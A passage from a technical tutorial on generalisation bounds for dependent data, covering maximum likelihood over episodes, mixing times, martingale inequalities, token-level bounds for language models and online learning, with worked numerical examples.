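### From whole episodes to single decisions

Shekhtman and colleagues show that dependent decisions count in full for maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that give the recorded data the highest probability. Their result requires independent episodes and a realisable problem, but not mixing or stationarity.

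The proof starts by treating each episode as one example. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q over episodes z is

d² = sum over z of (√p(z) − √q(z))²,

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no outcomes in common.

Suppose there are N candidate distributions, including the true one, p. The learner prefers a wrong candidate q only if the product of the ratios q(z)/p(z) over the m recorded episodes is at least 1. The square root of that product is then also at least 1. For a single episode, the expected value of √(q(z)/p(z)) is 1 − d²/2, so for m independent episodes the expected product is (1 − d²/2)^m, which is at most e^(−md²/2). By Markov's inequality, this also limits the probability of preferring q. A union bound over the candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,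 the learner's choice satisfies

d² ≤ 2 × ln(N/δ)/m.

For infinite classes, Shekhtman and colleagues use a fine grid of candidates, which makes the constant larger and adds a small approximation error.

So far the length of the episodes has played no part. It enters when we convert the distance between distributions into an error in the parameter. Long episodes make small differences in a parameter easier to detect, so two parameters whose episodes have similar distributions must be very close together. Near the true value θ*,

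d² ≈ ¼ × I(θ*) × (θ̂ − θ*)²,

where θ̂ is the estimate and I is the Fisher information of a whole episode. The Fisher information is the expected squared derivative of the log-probability of the data with respect to the parameter.

The log-probability of an episode is the sum of the log-probabilities of its decisions, each given the earlier ones. At the true parameter, the derivative of each of these terms has mean zero given the past. The products of different terms therefore vanish on average, as they did in the regression, and the Fisher information is a sum of T contributions. If the average contribution is i, then I = Ti and

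(θ̂ − θ*)² ≲ 8 × ln(N/δ)/(mTi).

The factor 1/m comes from the independent episodes and the factor 1/T from the information within them.

The approximation holds only near θ*, so the remaining steps show that the estimate θ̂ is close enough. The first and second derivatives of the log-probability, scaled by the Fisher information, must not have heavy tails. The Fisher information must also change by at most half between θ̂ and θ*. Each requirement sets a minimum number of episodes. Leaving aside other features of the problem, m has to exceed only a power of ln T if the log-probability is concave in the parameters, and T times such a power otherwise. Log B, with 200 episodes of 1,000 decisions, does not meet the不 second condition. Shekhtman and colleagues believe that the extra factor of T is an artefact of their proof.

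### A chain with two states

Consider a robot that is always in one of two rooms and stays where it is with probability θ at each step. If θ = 0.952, the correlation between its positions k steps apart is e^(−k/10), as in the running example. The maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is the share of transitions in which the robot stays. Whether it stays at a given step doesn't depend on which room it is in or on its earlier moves, so the m(T − 1) transitions are independent even though the positions are not.

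The Fisher information of an episode is (T − 1)/(θ(1 − θ)), which is about 2,200 for log A and 22,000 for log B. Suppose the learner chooses among 1,000 values of θ, one of which is correct, with δ = 0.05. The Hellinger bound gives d² ≤ 0.0099 for log A and d² ≤ 0.099 for log B. The bound for log B is ten times larger because log B has a tenth as many episodes. Each of those episodes has ten times the Fisher information, so dividing by the Fisher information cancels the difference, and the error in θ is at most about 0.004 for both logs. The approximation is accurate for this chain at these distances.

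The estimate has a standard error of about 0.0005 in both logs, so the bound is loose but depends on m and T in the right way. The decisions in log A count in full for this estimate, but for estimating the share of time spent in each room, their effective count is still only 11,100, about one-eighteenth of their number.

The general theorem is stricter than this calculation and requires m to exceed a constant times ln(T/(aδ))/(θ(1 − θ))², where a is a known lower limit on both θ and 1 − θ. With a = 0.04 and the unspecified constant set to 1, m must exceed 5,000 episodes, so neither log would qualify. A direct analysis of the coin flips requires only about 70 decisions on the same basis. Shekhtman and colleagues attribute part of the excess to a step that compares only the first transition of each episode.

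The full count fails for a parameter that each episode gives information about only once. Suppose the robot starts in the left-hand room with unknown probability q. Observing the starting room gives Fisher information of 1/(q(1 − q)) about q. Later positions add nothing once the starting room is known, so the squared error in q shrinks only as 1/m, however large T is. If q is 1/2, the standard error is 0.011 in log A and 0.035 in log B, even though both logs give equally precise estimates of θ. In a problem with many parameters, the full count requires the average information per decision to stay above a positive constant in every direction as T grows. If it falls as 1/T in one direction, the squared error in that direction shrinks only as 1/m.

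Dependent decisions can count in full even when a hidden condition affects the whole episode. Shekhtman and colleagues analyse episodes in which an unseen fair coin flip selects one of two chains with different staying probabilities. The coin's effect never fades, so the process does not mix in the usual sense, and a single episode could never reveal both probabilities. With many episodes, the squared error in each staying probability still shrinks as 1/(mT), up to logarithmic factors.

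Each episode must be long enough to identify which chain produced it. For staying probabilities of 0.95 and 0.75, this takes about 120 decisions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The number of episodes must also exceed a multiple of T. If the coin's bias were also unknown, each episode would reveal at most one flip, and the error in the bias would shrink only as 1/m.

### When the model is wrong

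For agnostic problems, dividing the sample size by the mixing time is sometimes unavoidable. Bresler and colleagues prove this for linear regression on a single stationary path of n decisions from a finite-state Markov chain. The inputs have p coordinates and length at most 1, and the output depends only on the current input and independent noise. The best linear rule has a coefficient vector of length at most 1 and a mean squared residual of σ².

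Consider all such problems with a mixing time of at most τ and a limit on the condition number, which measures how unevenly the inputs cover different directions. There are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, whenever n ≥ c₂p²τσ², every algorithm has an expected excess loss of at least

c₁ × τσ²p/n

on some problem in this class. The chains in the proof have condition numbers of up to 2p, so the class has to allow for these.

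In a simple example, the input x is either +1 or −1 and the output is always 1. A linear rule without a constant term predicts wx, so it cannot be right for both inputs. The best slope is the long-run average of x, and the least-squares estimate is the average of x in the log, so learning the slope means estimating the mean of a correlated sequence. If inputs k decisions apart have correlation e^(−k/10), 200,000 decisions count as only 10,000 independent ones. The residual stays the same while the input does, so repeated decisions also repeat the error. Adding a constant term would make the problem realisable, and a log containing both inputs would then determine the rule exactly.

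The full proof uses one such pair of inputs for each of the p coordinates. The chain stays in each state for about τ steps at a time, so the log contains few separate visits to each. Slightly changing the length of some visits alters the best coefficients. If the change is small enough, no algorithm can reliably determine from n decisions which version of the chain produced them, and the resulting uncertainty in the coefficients gives the lower bound.

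This is consistent with the 2024 result of Ziemann and colleagues, because their V is the variance of the whole sum. In the example with inputs of +1 and −1, V is about 20 times the variance of a single residual, so their main term reflects the same loss of evidence.

Bresler and colleagues also show that a learner can match their lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, by keeping one decision in every stretch of roughly τ × ln n and discarding the rest. If the noise is independent and has mean zero for every input, the lower bound becomes σ²p/n, which doesn't depend on the mixing time. A learner that runs many copies of stochastic gradient descent on interleaved parts of the path, then averages them, reaches this rate up to constants after a burn-in. The error of ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size can still be larger by a factor of τ. A realisable problem therefore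 makes the full count possible, but only if the algorithm makes use of all the data.

### Policy evaluation from one path

Duan and Wainwright (2022), in *Policy evaluation from a single path*, find the same divide in reinforcement learning. Their learner estimates a value function V, which gives the expected discounted reward from each state under a fixed policy. If the robot moves from state x to state x′, receives reward r(x) and discounts future rewards by γ, the true value function satisfies

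V(x) = r(x) + γ × E[V(x′)].

They compare transitions from one long path with independent transitions, each starting in a state drawn from the long-run distribution. Sampling transitions independently amounts to restarting the robot after every step.

When the function class contained the true value function, data from a single path and data with restarts gave almost the same error in the simulations once the sample was large enough. This is because the next state is a new random draw given the current one, so the difference between r(x) + γV(x′) and V(x) has mean zero given the past. When the class did not contain the true value function, a single path gave larger errors than restarts did, and slower mixing made them worse. In that case, even the best function in the class leaves an error that depends on the state, and this error persists as long as the robot remains in similar states.

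Looking further ahead can reduce the problem without restarts. The learner can add up K discounted rewards and use the estimated value of the state K steps later, instead of using one reward and the estimated value of the next state. With γ = 0.9, the weight on the estimated value falls from 0.9 at K = 1 to 0.35 at K = 10, so the result depends less on the faulty model. In the simulations, raising K from 1 to 5 or 10 substantially reduced the error when the model was wrong and the chain mixed slowly, but made little difference when the model was right or the chain mixed quickly.

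### Replacing the product with a sum

*Generalization for slowly mixing processes* (Maurer, 2023) takes a different approach, which requires a rule with almost no training error. If the rule is right at every recorded point and its loss changes slowly between nearby points, it should also be right on new data that fall close to the recorded points.

Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and change by at most s times the distance between two points. Choose a lag τ, which need not be the mixing time. Let G be s times the average distance from a recorded point to the nearest point at least τ steps earlier. Let φ(τ) be a mixing coefficient like β(τ), but for a single future decision and the worst possible past. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such rule has an expected loss of at most

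largest training loss + 2G + φ(τ) + sD × e × ln(1/δ)/(n − τ),

where D is the greatest distance between any two points. The largest training loss covers only the first n − τ decisions.

In the May 2023 version, the theorem is false for lags τ greater than 1. The proof needs the probability that a decision is far from the log given only what happened at least τ steps earlier, but it applies an inequality that conditions on everything up to the previous step. As a counterexample, suppose a floor is dry or wet with equal probability and switches with probability one in a million at each step. Take τ = 5 million, n = τ + 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The first 1,000 and the last 1,000 decisions all have the same floor condition with probability about one half. A rule that is always right in that condition and always wrong in the other has an expected loss of 0.5, but with sD = 1 the theorem would limit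 that loss to less than 0.01.

We can repair the proof by applying the inequality separately to every τ-th decision and averaging the results. This multiplies the last term by τ and leaves the others unchanged. The mixing time therefore reappears, but it multiplies only ln(1/δ), not the complexity of the class.

For example, suppose the robot faces 1,000 equally likely situations, all at distance 1 from one another, and s = 1. At τ = 60, about 5 per cent of the 200,000 decisions are in situations that the robot had not met at least 60 steps earlier, so 2G is about 0.105. The two remaining terms are each about 0.0025. A rule with no training error would therefore have an expected loss of at most 0.11. This holds across all 2^1000 rules, one for each assignment of right and wrong answers to the 1,000 situations. For a class of that size, Paulin's inequality gives a gap of 0.33.

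The advantage depends on the data staying close to points already in the log. *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* also shows that, in the worst case, G grows with the mixing time and with the number of small regions needed to cover the data. G depends on how soon the process returns to each region, which can happen long before it mixes. If a robot patrols a fixed circuit with slight random delays, its position may depend on its starting point for a very long time, but it has visited every place after about one lap. High-dimensional data with no simpler structure rarely come close to earlier points, so the bound is of little use for them.

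### Conditions for each count

The table gives the conditions for each count when the aim is to estimate p parameters or to bound the excess loss. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Effective count | Rate | When it is justified | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes, m | p/m | The episodes are independent and the problem is realisable. No mixing is necessary. A parameter that each episode reveals only once cannot do better. | Shekhtman and colleagues |
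| Decisions divided by the mixing time, mT/κ | κp/(mT) | Dependence fades exponentially and episodes are longer than 2κ. For a wrong linear model on a single path, no method can avoid a factor of the mixing time in the worst case. | Shekhtman and colleagues; Bresler and colleagues |
| Decisions adjusted for correlated errors, mTσ²/V | Vp/(mT) | The loss is the square loss, the data are stationary and mix fast enough, and the class is weakly sub-Gaussian and either convex or realisable. The log must exceed the burn-in. | Ziemann and colleagues |
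| All decisions, mT, in linear regression | p/(mT) | The errors have mean zero given the past and the inputs vary in every direction. Either m exceeds a multiple of p, or the data mix and mT exceeds about τp. | Tu and colleagues |
| All decisions, mT, in maximum likelihood | p/(mT) | The problem is realisable, information about every parameter keeps growing with T, and there are enough independent episodes for the estimate to be close to the truth. | Shekhtman and colleagues |

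## Bounds that count every decision by conditioning on the past

Regression and maximum likelihood can use every decision because their errors have mean zero given the past. The same property gives a generalisation bound that uses all n decisions for any loss between 0 and 1, even if the process never mixes and the model is wrong. However, the bound covers only the histories that occurred.

### Azuma's inequality

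Let h be a rule fixed before looking at the data. Let ℓₜ be its loss on decision t, and let cₜ be the expected value of that loss given everything that happened earlier. This is the average loss we would see if we could repeat decision t many times from the same history. The difference Dₜ = cₜ − ℓₜ has mean zero given the past, so it is a martingale difference.

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality needs independence to separate the factors in the expectation. With martingale differences, we can remove them one at a time instead. Once we know everything before the last decision, the only random factor left is e^(λDₙ). Its conditional mean is at most e^(λ²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma, because Dₙ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. Hence

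E[e^(λ(D₁ + … + Dₙ))] ≤ e^(λ²/8) × E[e^(λ(D₁ + … + Dₙ₋₁))].

Repeating this step n times gives e^(nλ²/8), the same as for independent data. Write c̄ for the average of the cₜ. Then

P(c̄(h) − L̂(h) ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

This is Azuma's inequality, a version of which Kazuoki Azuma published in 1967. For one rule and δ = 0.05, it limits the difference to 0.0027 in both logs. The union bound applies as before, so the limit for the whole class with ln|H| = 50 is 0.0115.

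This is the same figure we got by wrongly treating all 200,000 decisions as independent. Here it is valid, but it bounds c̄(h) − L̂(h) instead of L(h) − L̂(h), so it covers only new outcomes in the recorded situations.

The meaning of c̄ also depends on what we include in the past. In the running example, suppose the loss depends only on the robot's current situation. If the past includes that situation, cₜ always equals ℓₜ and the bound is trivial. If the past stops at the previous decision, the robot stays where it was with probability 0.905 and otherwise moves to a fresh situation, so

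cₜ = 0.905 × ℓₜ₋₁ + 0.095 × L(h).

Averaged over one unbroken log, c̄ − L̂ is then 0.095 × (L − L̂), apart from a negligible effect at the two ends. Since c̄ − L̂ is at most 0.0115, L − L̂ is at most 0.121. This guarantee covers new situations but is looser than the 0.091 from Paulin's inequality. It again requires knowing the mixing rate, which is how quickly the robot's situation stops depending on earlier ones.

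### A coin toss that decides the whole episode

Suppose a fair coin toss at the start of an episode fixes a rule's loss at every decision, at 0 for heads and 1 for tails. Before the first decision nobody knows the result, so c₁ = 1/2. The first loss reveals the result, so cₜ = ℓₜ and Dₜ = 0 at every later decision.

In a single episode of 200,000 decisions, c̄ and L̂ therefore differ by only 1/400,000. If the coin lands heads, the training loss is 0, and Azuma's inequality gives a correct upper bound of 0.0027 on c̄, but the expected loss in the next episode is 1/2. Another million decisions from the same episode would tighten the bound on c̄ but provide no more information about the next episode.

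To see what is missing, split the gap into two parts:

L(h) − L̂(h) = [L(h) − c̄(h)] + [c̄(h) − L̂(h)].

Azuma's inequality bounds c̄ − L̂. The difference L − c̄ depends on how typical the recorded histories were, and bounding it requires independent episodes, mixing or some other assumption about the process. If each episode has its own coin toss, a bound that counts episodes shows that L − L̂ for one rule is at most 0.027 in log A and 0.087 in log B.

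### Documents and tokens in language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, meaning bounds better than random guessing. It treated each document as one independent example and measured loss as the average number of bits per token, where a token to which the model gave probability p contributes −log₂ p bits.

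This loss has no upper limit, because p can be arbitrarily small. They therefore mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing over the V tokens in the vocabulary, which limits the loss to a range of log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α) bits. Their bound replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is a weight they assigned to each model before seeing the data. Models that compress to smaller files get larger weights. For a model that compresses to C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

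There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the model had to compress to a very small file. Lotfi and colleagues trained a restricted form of GPT-2 that a short list of numbers could describe. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, had a bound of 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. A normally trained GPT-2 had a held-out loss of 4.35 bits per token, but its bound was 70.76.

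Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, then counted tokens by applying Azuma's inequality. Let n be the number of tokens and Δ the root-mean-square range of the loss across them. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h satisfies

c̄(h) ≤ L̂(h) + Δ × √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

They computed the bound on OpenWebText, which has 9 billion tokens, and on Amber, which has 1.2 trillion. The larger counts allowed them to use much larger models, including Meta's LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. These models needed no special training, but their weights had to be rounded afterwards.

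| Model | Unit counted | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters), restricted training | Documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 (124 million), normal training | Documents | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 (124 million), normal training | Tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, two bits per weight | Tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B, two bits per weight | Tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

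A rough calculation shows how much the bound depends on whether it counts tokens or documents. At two bits per weight, LLaMA2-70B is about 140 billion bits, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 97 billion. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the square root is about 0.20. If the loss has a range of 18 bits, the model's size adds 3.6 bits to the bound. The 7-billion-parameter model's size adds only 1.1 bits, which explains why that model has the better bound despite fitting the data less well. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, counting documents instead of tokens would multiply the 3.6 bits by about 32.

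The document-level bound covers new documents, but the token-level bound covers only new next tokens after contexts already in the data. Lotfi and colleagues note that it does not extend to different contexts. The toss in the coin example corresponds to anything that stays fixed through a document, such as its topic or author.

They argue that c̄ is still informative, because many different tokens could follow most contexts and a model can't do well just by memorising the ones that did. They used LLaMA2-7B to generate alternative next tokens and found that these remained varied even late in a passage. They also estimated c̄ for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a correlation of 97.9 per cent with accuracy on other language tasks. This is weak evidence that c̄ predicts performance on new documents, since it comes from only four model sizes and larger models tend to do better on almost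 any measure.

Lotfi and colleagues' comparison with simpler models is more persuasive. They computed the same bound for Markov chains that predict each token from the previous k. The bound was lowest at k = 1, at 10.5 bits, and rose to 22.4 bits at k = 4 because the chain had to store so many counts. For GPT-2 models limited to the same contexts, the bound fell from 11.1 bits at k = 1 to 7.9 bits at k = 4. The bound therefore reflects longer patterns that a table of short phrases can't store compactly.

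A guarantee that covers only the recorded contexts suits some uses. Biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and use a model to choose which amino acids to change. If the starting sequences come from the training data, such a guarantee is close to what they need. Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 1.62 bits per amino acid for an antibody model with 94 million parameters, compared with 4.86 for random guessing.

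### Later bounds for language models

Azuma's inequality uses only the range of the loss. Freedman's inequality (1975) also uses the variance of each loss given the past, much as Bernstein's inequality does for independent data. In the running example, this variance is at most 0.0475 on average for a rule with c̄ = 0.05. For all rules with average variance this low, Freedman's inequality lowers the limit on c̄ − L̂ from 0.0115 to about 0.005.

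For text, we can't compute the conditional variance because we don't know the true probabilities of the next token. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, proved a version that needs only the log. It compares each observed loss with the loss we would expect if the model's own probabilities were correct. They measure loss in nats, which use natural logarithms, so one nat is about 1.44 bits. For a model with N parameters stored at b bits each, define

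C = (N/n) × b × ln 2,

leaving out a negligible term for the failure probability. The expected loss c̄ of the rounded and smoothed model exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

C ln V + S√C + √(2C) + the increase in training loss from rounding,

where S measures the variation in the loss.

Finzi and colleagues give a typical example with 20 tokens per parameter, three bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000. They round C to 1/9, so the four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, or 1.8 in all. The training loss is around 2 nats, and random guessing would give a loss of 10.8 nats. With the same C and a range of 10.8 nats, Azuma's inequality would give a term of 2.5 nats, even before adding the terms for rounding and smoothing.

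Finzi and colleagues tested the theory on the Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter throughout, the bounds became tighter as the models grew, because the loss varied less and rounding the parameters raised it less. The largest term, C ln V, shrinks only if larger models need fewer bits per parameter. They argue that larger models do, because the information a model absorbs in training grows more slowly than its number of parameters. The bound still covers only recorded contexts.

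Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, again consider new documents. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most language models. The paper models the probability of the next token as depending on two unknown functions of the preceding tokens. One is shared by all documents and represents general patterns of language. The other is drawn afresh for each document and represents its context, such as a conversation in a bar. This hidden context plays the role of the coin toss.

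For m documents of T tokens, the transformer's excess loss on the next token of a new document is at most of order

V/m + m^(−2s₁/(2s₁ + d₁)) + T^(−2s₂/(2s₂ + d₂)),

leaving out logarithms and a term that is negligible for a large vocabulary. Here s₁ and d₁ are the smoothness and dimension of the common function, and s₂ and d₂ are those of the document's own function. The vocabulary and the common function have to be learned across documents, so their terms shrink only with m. The length T matters because the transformer has to infer a new document's context from the text so far. If s₂ = 1 and d₂ = 2, the last term falls as 1/√T, so documents four times as long halve it. With d₂ = 10, they would have to be 64 times as long.

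The theorem covers a transformer trained to predict only the final token of each document, whereas real training uses every token. Kong and colleagues leave open whether longer documents could also speed up learning of the common function. They consider this less important in practice because there are usually far more documents than tokens in each one. The result also relies on their model of text, which they describe as a starting point for analysis, not a realistic way to generate text.

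The bound from Kavian and colleagues, which divides the number of tokens by τ_min, also covers new sequences and does not require the true process to be in the model class. But if the state includes a topic that lasts for a whole document, τ_min is 4T, so the effective count is a quarter of the number of documents.

| Bound | New data covered | Effective count | Main assumption about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
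| Lotfi and colleagues, document level | New documents | Documents | Documents are independent |
| Lotfi and colleagues, token level | New next tokens after recorded contexts | Tokens | None about dependence |
| Finzi and colleagues | New next tokens after recorded contexts | Tokens | None about dependence |
| Kavian and colleagues | New sequences | Tokens divided by τ_min | Sequences are independent and Markov |
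| Kong and colleagues | The next token of new documents | Documents, with a separate term for length | Text follows the two-function model |

### Learners that update as data arrive

An online learner changes its rule as data arrive, instead of choosing one at the end. Let hₜ be the rule it uses for decision t, chosen from earlier decisions only. Given the past, hₜ is fixed, so cₜ(hₜ) − ℓₜ(hₜ) is a martingale difference even though the rule keeps changing. By Azuma's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

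average of cₜ(hₜ) ≤ average of ℓₜ(hₜ) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The bound has no ln|H| term because the learner chooses each rule before seeing the decision used to test it. With 200,000 decisions, the margin is 0.0027 for a class of any size.

The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single rule in hindsight. Replacing the learner's loss with the best rule's loss plus the regret gives

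average of cₜ(hₜ) ≤ min L̂(h) + regret/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

If the examples are independent, cₜ(hₜ) is L(hₜ), the expected loss on a new example. Online-to-batch conversion then turns a good online learner into a good rule for new data. If we pick one of the successive rules at random, its expected loss is the average we have just bounded. If the loss is convex in the prediction, averaging the rules' predictions does at least as well.

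For a finite class, the learner can give every rule a weight and lower it whenever the rule does badly. The best-known version multiplies the weight by e^(−η × loss) after each decision, for some learning rate η > 0. If we score the learner by the weighted average loss of the rules and choose η well, its regret per decision is at most √(ln|H|/(2n)) on any sequence. In the running example this is 0.0112, and adding the margin of 0.0027 gives a total margin of 0.0139 over the best rule's training loss. The union bound gave 0.0115, so in the worst case a large class still increases the margin, now through the regret. But if we have recorded the online loss, we can use it directly with the margin of 0.0027.

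With dependent data, cₜ(hₜ) again refers only to the recorded history. In a single long episode governed by a coin toss, the learner could discover the result after one decision, switch to a suitable rule and make almost no further errors. Its low error rate would not show that any of its rules works in the next episode.

If episodes are independent, we can fix this by changing the rule only between episodes. Each rule's average loss over its episode is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss in a new one. The margin becomes √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), which is 0.027 for log A and 0.087 for log B. These margins are much smaller than the 0.115 and 0.364 from the union bound, but they apply to the average of the successive rules, including poor early ones, so they don't guarantee that the final rule is good.

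### Infinite classes and sequential Rademacher complexity

Azuma's inequality and the union bound cover any finite class. For infinite classes, the usual measures of complexity can fail when data depend on the past. The standard example is the class of threshold rules, which predict 1 if a number x between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. This class has a Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of only 1, because no threshold can label a smaller number 1 and a larger number 0.

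Thresholds are easy to learn from independent data. Suppose each x is uniform between 0 and 1 and a fixed threshold determines every label. A learner that sets θ to the smallest x labelled 1 has an expected error below 1/(n + 1) after n examples, or about 5 in a million after 200,000.

Now suppose each x depends on the earlier labels and every label is a fair coin flip. The first x is 1/2. If its label is 1, the next x is 1/4, and if it is 0, the next is 3/4. Each later x also halves the interval of thresholds that fit the labels so far. Some threshold therefore fits all n labels, with training loss 0. But each label was a fair coin flip given the past, so c̄ is 1/2 for every threshold. The difference between c̄ and L̂ is therefore 1/2 for the fitted threshold, however long the sequence is.

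Thresholds are equally hard to learn online. An adversary can choose the same kind of sequence and always give the label the learner did not predict. A deterministic learner is then wrong every time, although some threshold labels the whole sequence correctly.

The Littlestone dimension measures how long an adversary can continue in this way. It is the largest number of successive questions, each allowed to depend on the earlier answers, for which every possible sequence of yes-or-no answers fits some rule in the class. *A Characterization of Multioutput Learnability* notes that this dimension exactly determines which classes of two-label rules are learnable online. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) states that the dimension is infinite for thresholds. It also states that choosing the rule with the lowest training loss, the standard method for independent data, can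 fail even for classes that are learnable online.

Every sequence of answers needs a different rule, so a finite class has a Littlestone dimension of at most log₂|H|, which is 72 in the running example. An adversary could therefore keep halving the interval for at most 72 of the 200,000 decisions, so the finite-class bound still holds.

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, developed a measure that also works for losses with more than two values. Ordinary Rademacher complexity attaches random signs to a fixed list of examples. Their sequential version arranges the examples in a binary tree. The first example is at the root, and each random sign determines whether we go left or right to the next one. If xₜ is the example we reach at step t and εₜ = ±1 is its sign, the sequential Rademacher complexity of a class of functions F is

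the maximum over trees of E[max over f in F of (1/n) × (ε₁f(x₁) + … + εₙf(xₙ))].

Twice this quantity, computed for the losses of the rules, bounds the expected value of the largest difference c̄(h) − L̂(h) in the class. For the threshold rules themselves, the tree can follow the halving procedure, so that some threshold outputs 1 at every plus sign and 0 at every minus sign. On average, half the signs are plus, so the complexity is 1/2 for every n. With independent examples, the ordinary complexity of thresholds falls as 1/√n.

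The maximum over trees allows for the worst possible dependence, which a robot's log may not contain. *Online Learning* (2011) defines a version of the complexity for a given data distribution. This version equals the ordinary Rademacher complexity when examples are independent and never exceeds the worst-case value. A class can therefore have a useful bound for one kind of dependent data even if no bound holds for every kind, but to use it we need to know something about how the data arise.

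According to *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021), early upper and lower bounds on agnostic online learning differed by a logarithmic factor, and the work on sequential Rademacher complexity left open the exact rate for classes of finite Littlestone dimension.

### A pair of examples at each step

Sequential Rademacher complexity depends on the class and not on the learner, even though some learners can use a rich class without fitting noise. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, measure how strongly a particular learner's output depends on its data.

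For the proof, they suppose that each round produces two candidate examples, drawn independently from the same distribution given the learner's history. A fair coin flip Uₜ selects one. The learner sees only that example and updates to a new rule Wₜ, while the other example serves as a test. The gap for the round is the loss of Wₜ on the unseen example minus its loss on the seen one.

The earlier method for independent data drew all the pairs in advance and then compared the actual coin flips with alternatives in which some coins landed the other way. This fails when the data depend on the learner, because a different example in round 3 could change the candidates in round 4. Futami and Fujisawa therefore hold the history and the current pair fixed and compare only the two possible results of the current flip.

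Let Lₜ be the loss of Wₜ on candidate 0. If the learner fits whatever it has just seen, Lₜ tends to be lower when the coin selected candidate 0, so the loss reveals something about the coin. The conditional mutual information I(Lₜ; Uₜ | Gₜ) measures how much it reveals, where Gₜ consists of the learner's history and the current pair. For losses between 0 and 1, the average gap over n rounds is at most

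(2/n) × the sum over t of √(2 × I(Lₜ; Uₜ | Gₜ)).

A looser bound replaces the loss with the whole rule Wₜ, which may reveal more about the coin. Neither bound requires mixing, and neither has to shrink as n grows. Suppose a learner always predicts the label it has just seen, and the next label differs with probability 0.1. Its loss on the selected example is always 0, but the two candidates differ 18 per cent of the time, so the gap is 0.18 in every round. The bound is correct but useless, at about 1.0. Futami and Fujisawa also prove a version in which the information is not under a square root. This version requires a suitable limit on the variance, and it can be much tighter when there is little information.

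They tested the main bounds in a simulation with 21 threshold rules between −1 and 1. The true threshold was 0, and each label was wrong with probability 0.1. In each round, the input came from the whole range with probability 0.3 and otherwise from near the learner's current average threshold, so the data depended on what the learner had already seen. The learner kept a weight for each rule, multiplied it by e^(−0.2) each time that rule made a mistake, and drew Wₜ at random according to the weights.

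| Rounds | Average gap | Bound from the loss | Bound from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.036 | 0.101 | 0.121 |
| 50 | 0.031 | 0.091 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.071 | 0.094 |
| 200 | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.070 |

The figures are averages over 20,000 runs. At 200 rounds, the bound from the loss was about four times the true gap. Applying Azuma's argument to all 21 rules would limit the expected value of the largest c̄ − L̂ to √(ln 21/400), or 0.087. This comparison is rough because Futami and Fujisawa's gap measures each new rule in the round that produced it, while c̄ − L̂ measures one rule over all 200 rounds.

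The bounds became looser when the learner reacted more strongly to each mistake. When the factor went from e^(−0.05) to e^(−1), the average gap at 200 rounds rose from 0.008 to 0.013, while the bound from the loss rose from 0.023 to 0.066. Changing the factor also changed which inputs the learner saw, so the gap did not grow only because the learner fit each example more closely.

The imagined coin flips form the same kind of binary tree as in sequential Rademacher complexity, with each flip determining which example comes next. If the losses are binary and some rule fits every example along the path, Futami and Fujisawa bound the total information using the Littlestone dimension. They also study a threshold learner that looks for new examples only below its current threshold. Thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, which makes the worst-case bound uninformative. However, this learner's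 total information is only about ln n, and the average gap is at most of order ln(n)/n.

Online-to-batch conversion evaluates a rule before the learner updates it on the current example, whereas this gap is measured after the update. Before the update, the rule can't depend on the current coin flip, so the information and the expected gap are both zero. After the update, the gap measures how closely the learner fits its latest example, which doesn't directly show whether the final rule has overfitted the whole log.

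Futami and Fujisawa could calculate the information in their simulation because they knew how each pair was generated. A real log contains only one example from each pair, so we need a model of the data or a theoretical limit on the information. The bounds also hold only on average over repeated runs. Both candidates share the same history, including the result of any coin toss made at the start of the episode, so we again can't infer anything about the next episode from a small gap.

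## How the horizon enters the bound

Most of the bounds so far limit the average loss per decision. We often care instead about the total over a whole episode, such as the number of mistakes or the reward the robot collects in one delivery. The episode length T then enters the bound, and its effect depends on how we add up reward and on whether the learner's actions determine the situations it encounters.

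### Returns and their ranges

Paulin's inequality limited the gap to 0.091 per decision in both logs. Expected values add up even when decisions depend on one another, so the gap for the total loss of an episode is at most 9.1 in log A and 91 in log B. With Λ = ln|H| + ln(1/δ) = 53.0 as before, the gap per decision is at most √(Λτ_min/(2mT)), so the gap per episode is at most

T × √(Λτ_min/(2mT)) = √(Λτ_minT/(2m)).

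With m fixed, making episodes ten times as long raises this limit by a factor of only 3.2, because the extra decisions also supply evidence.

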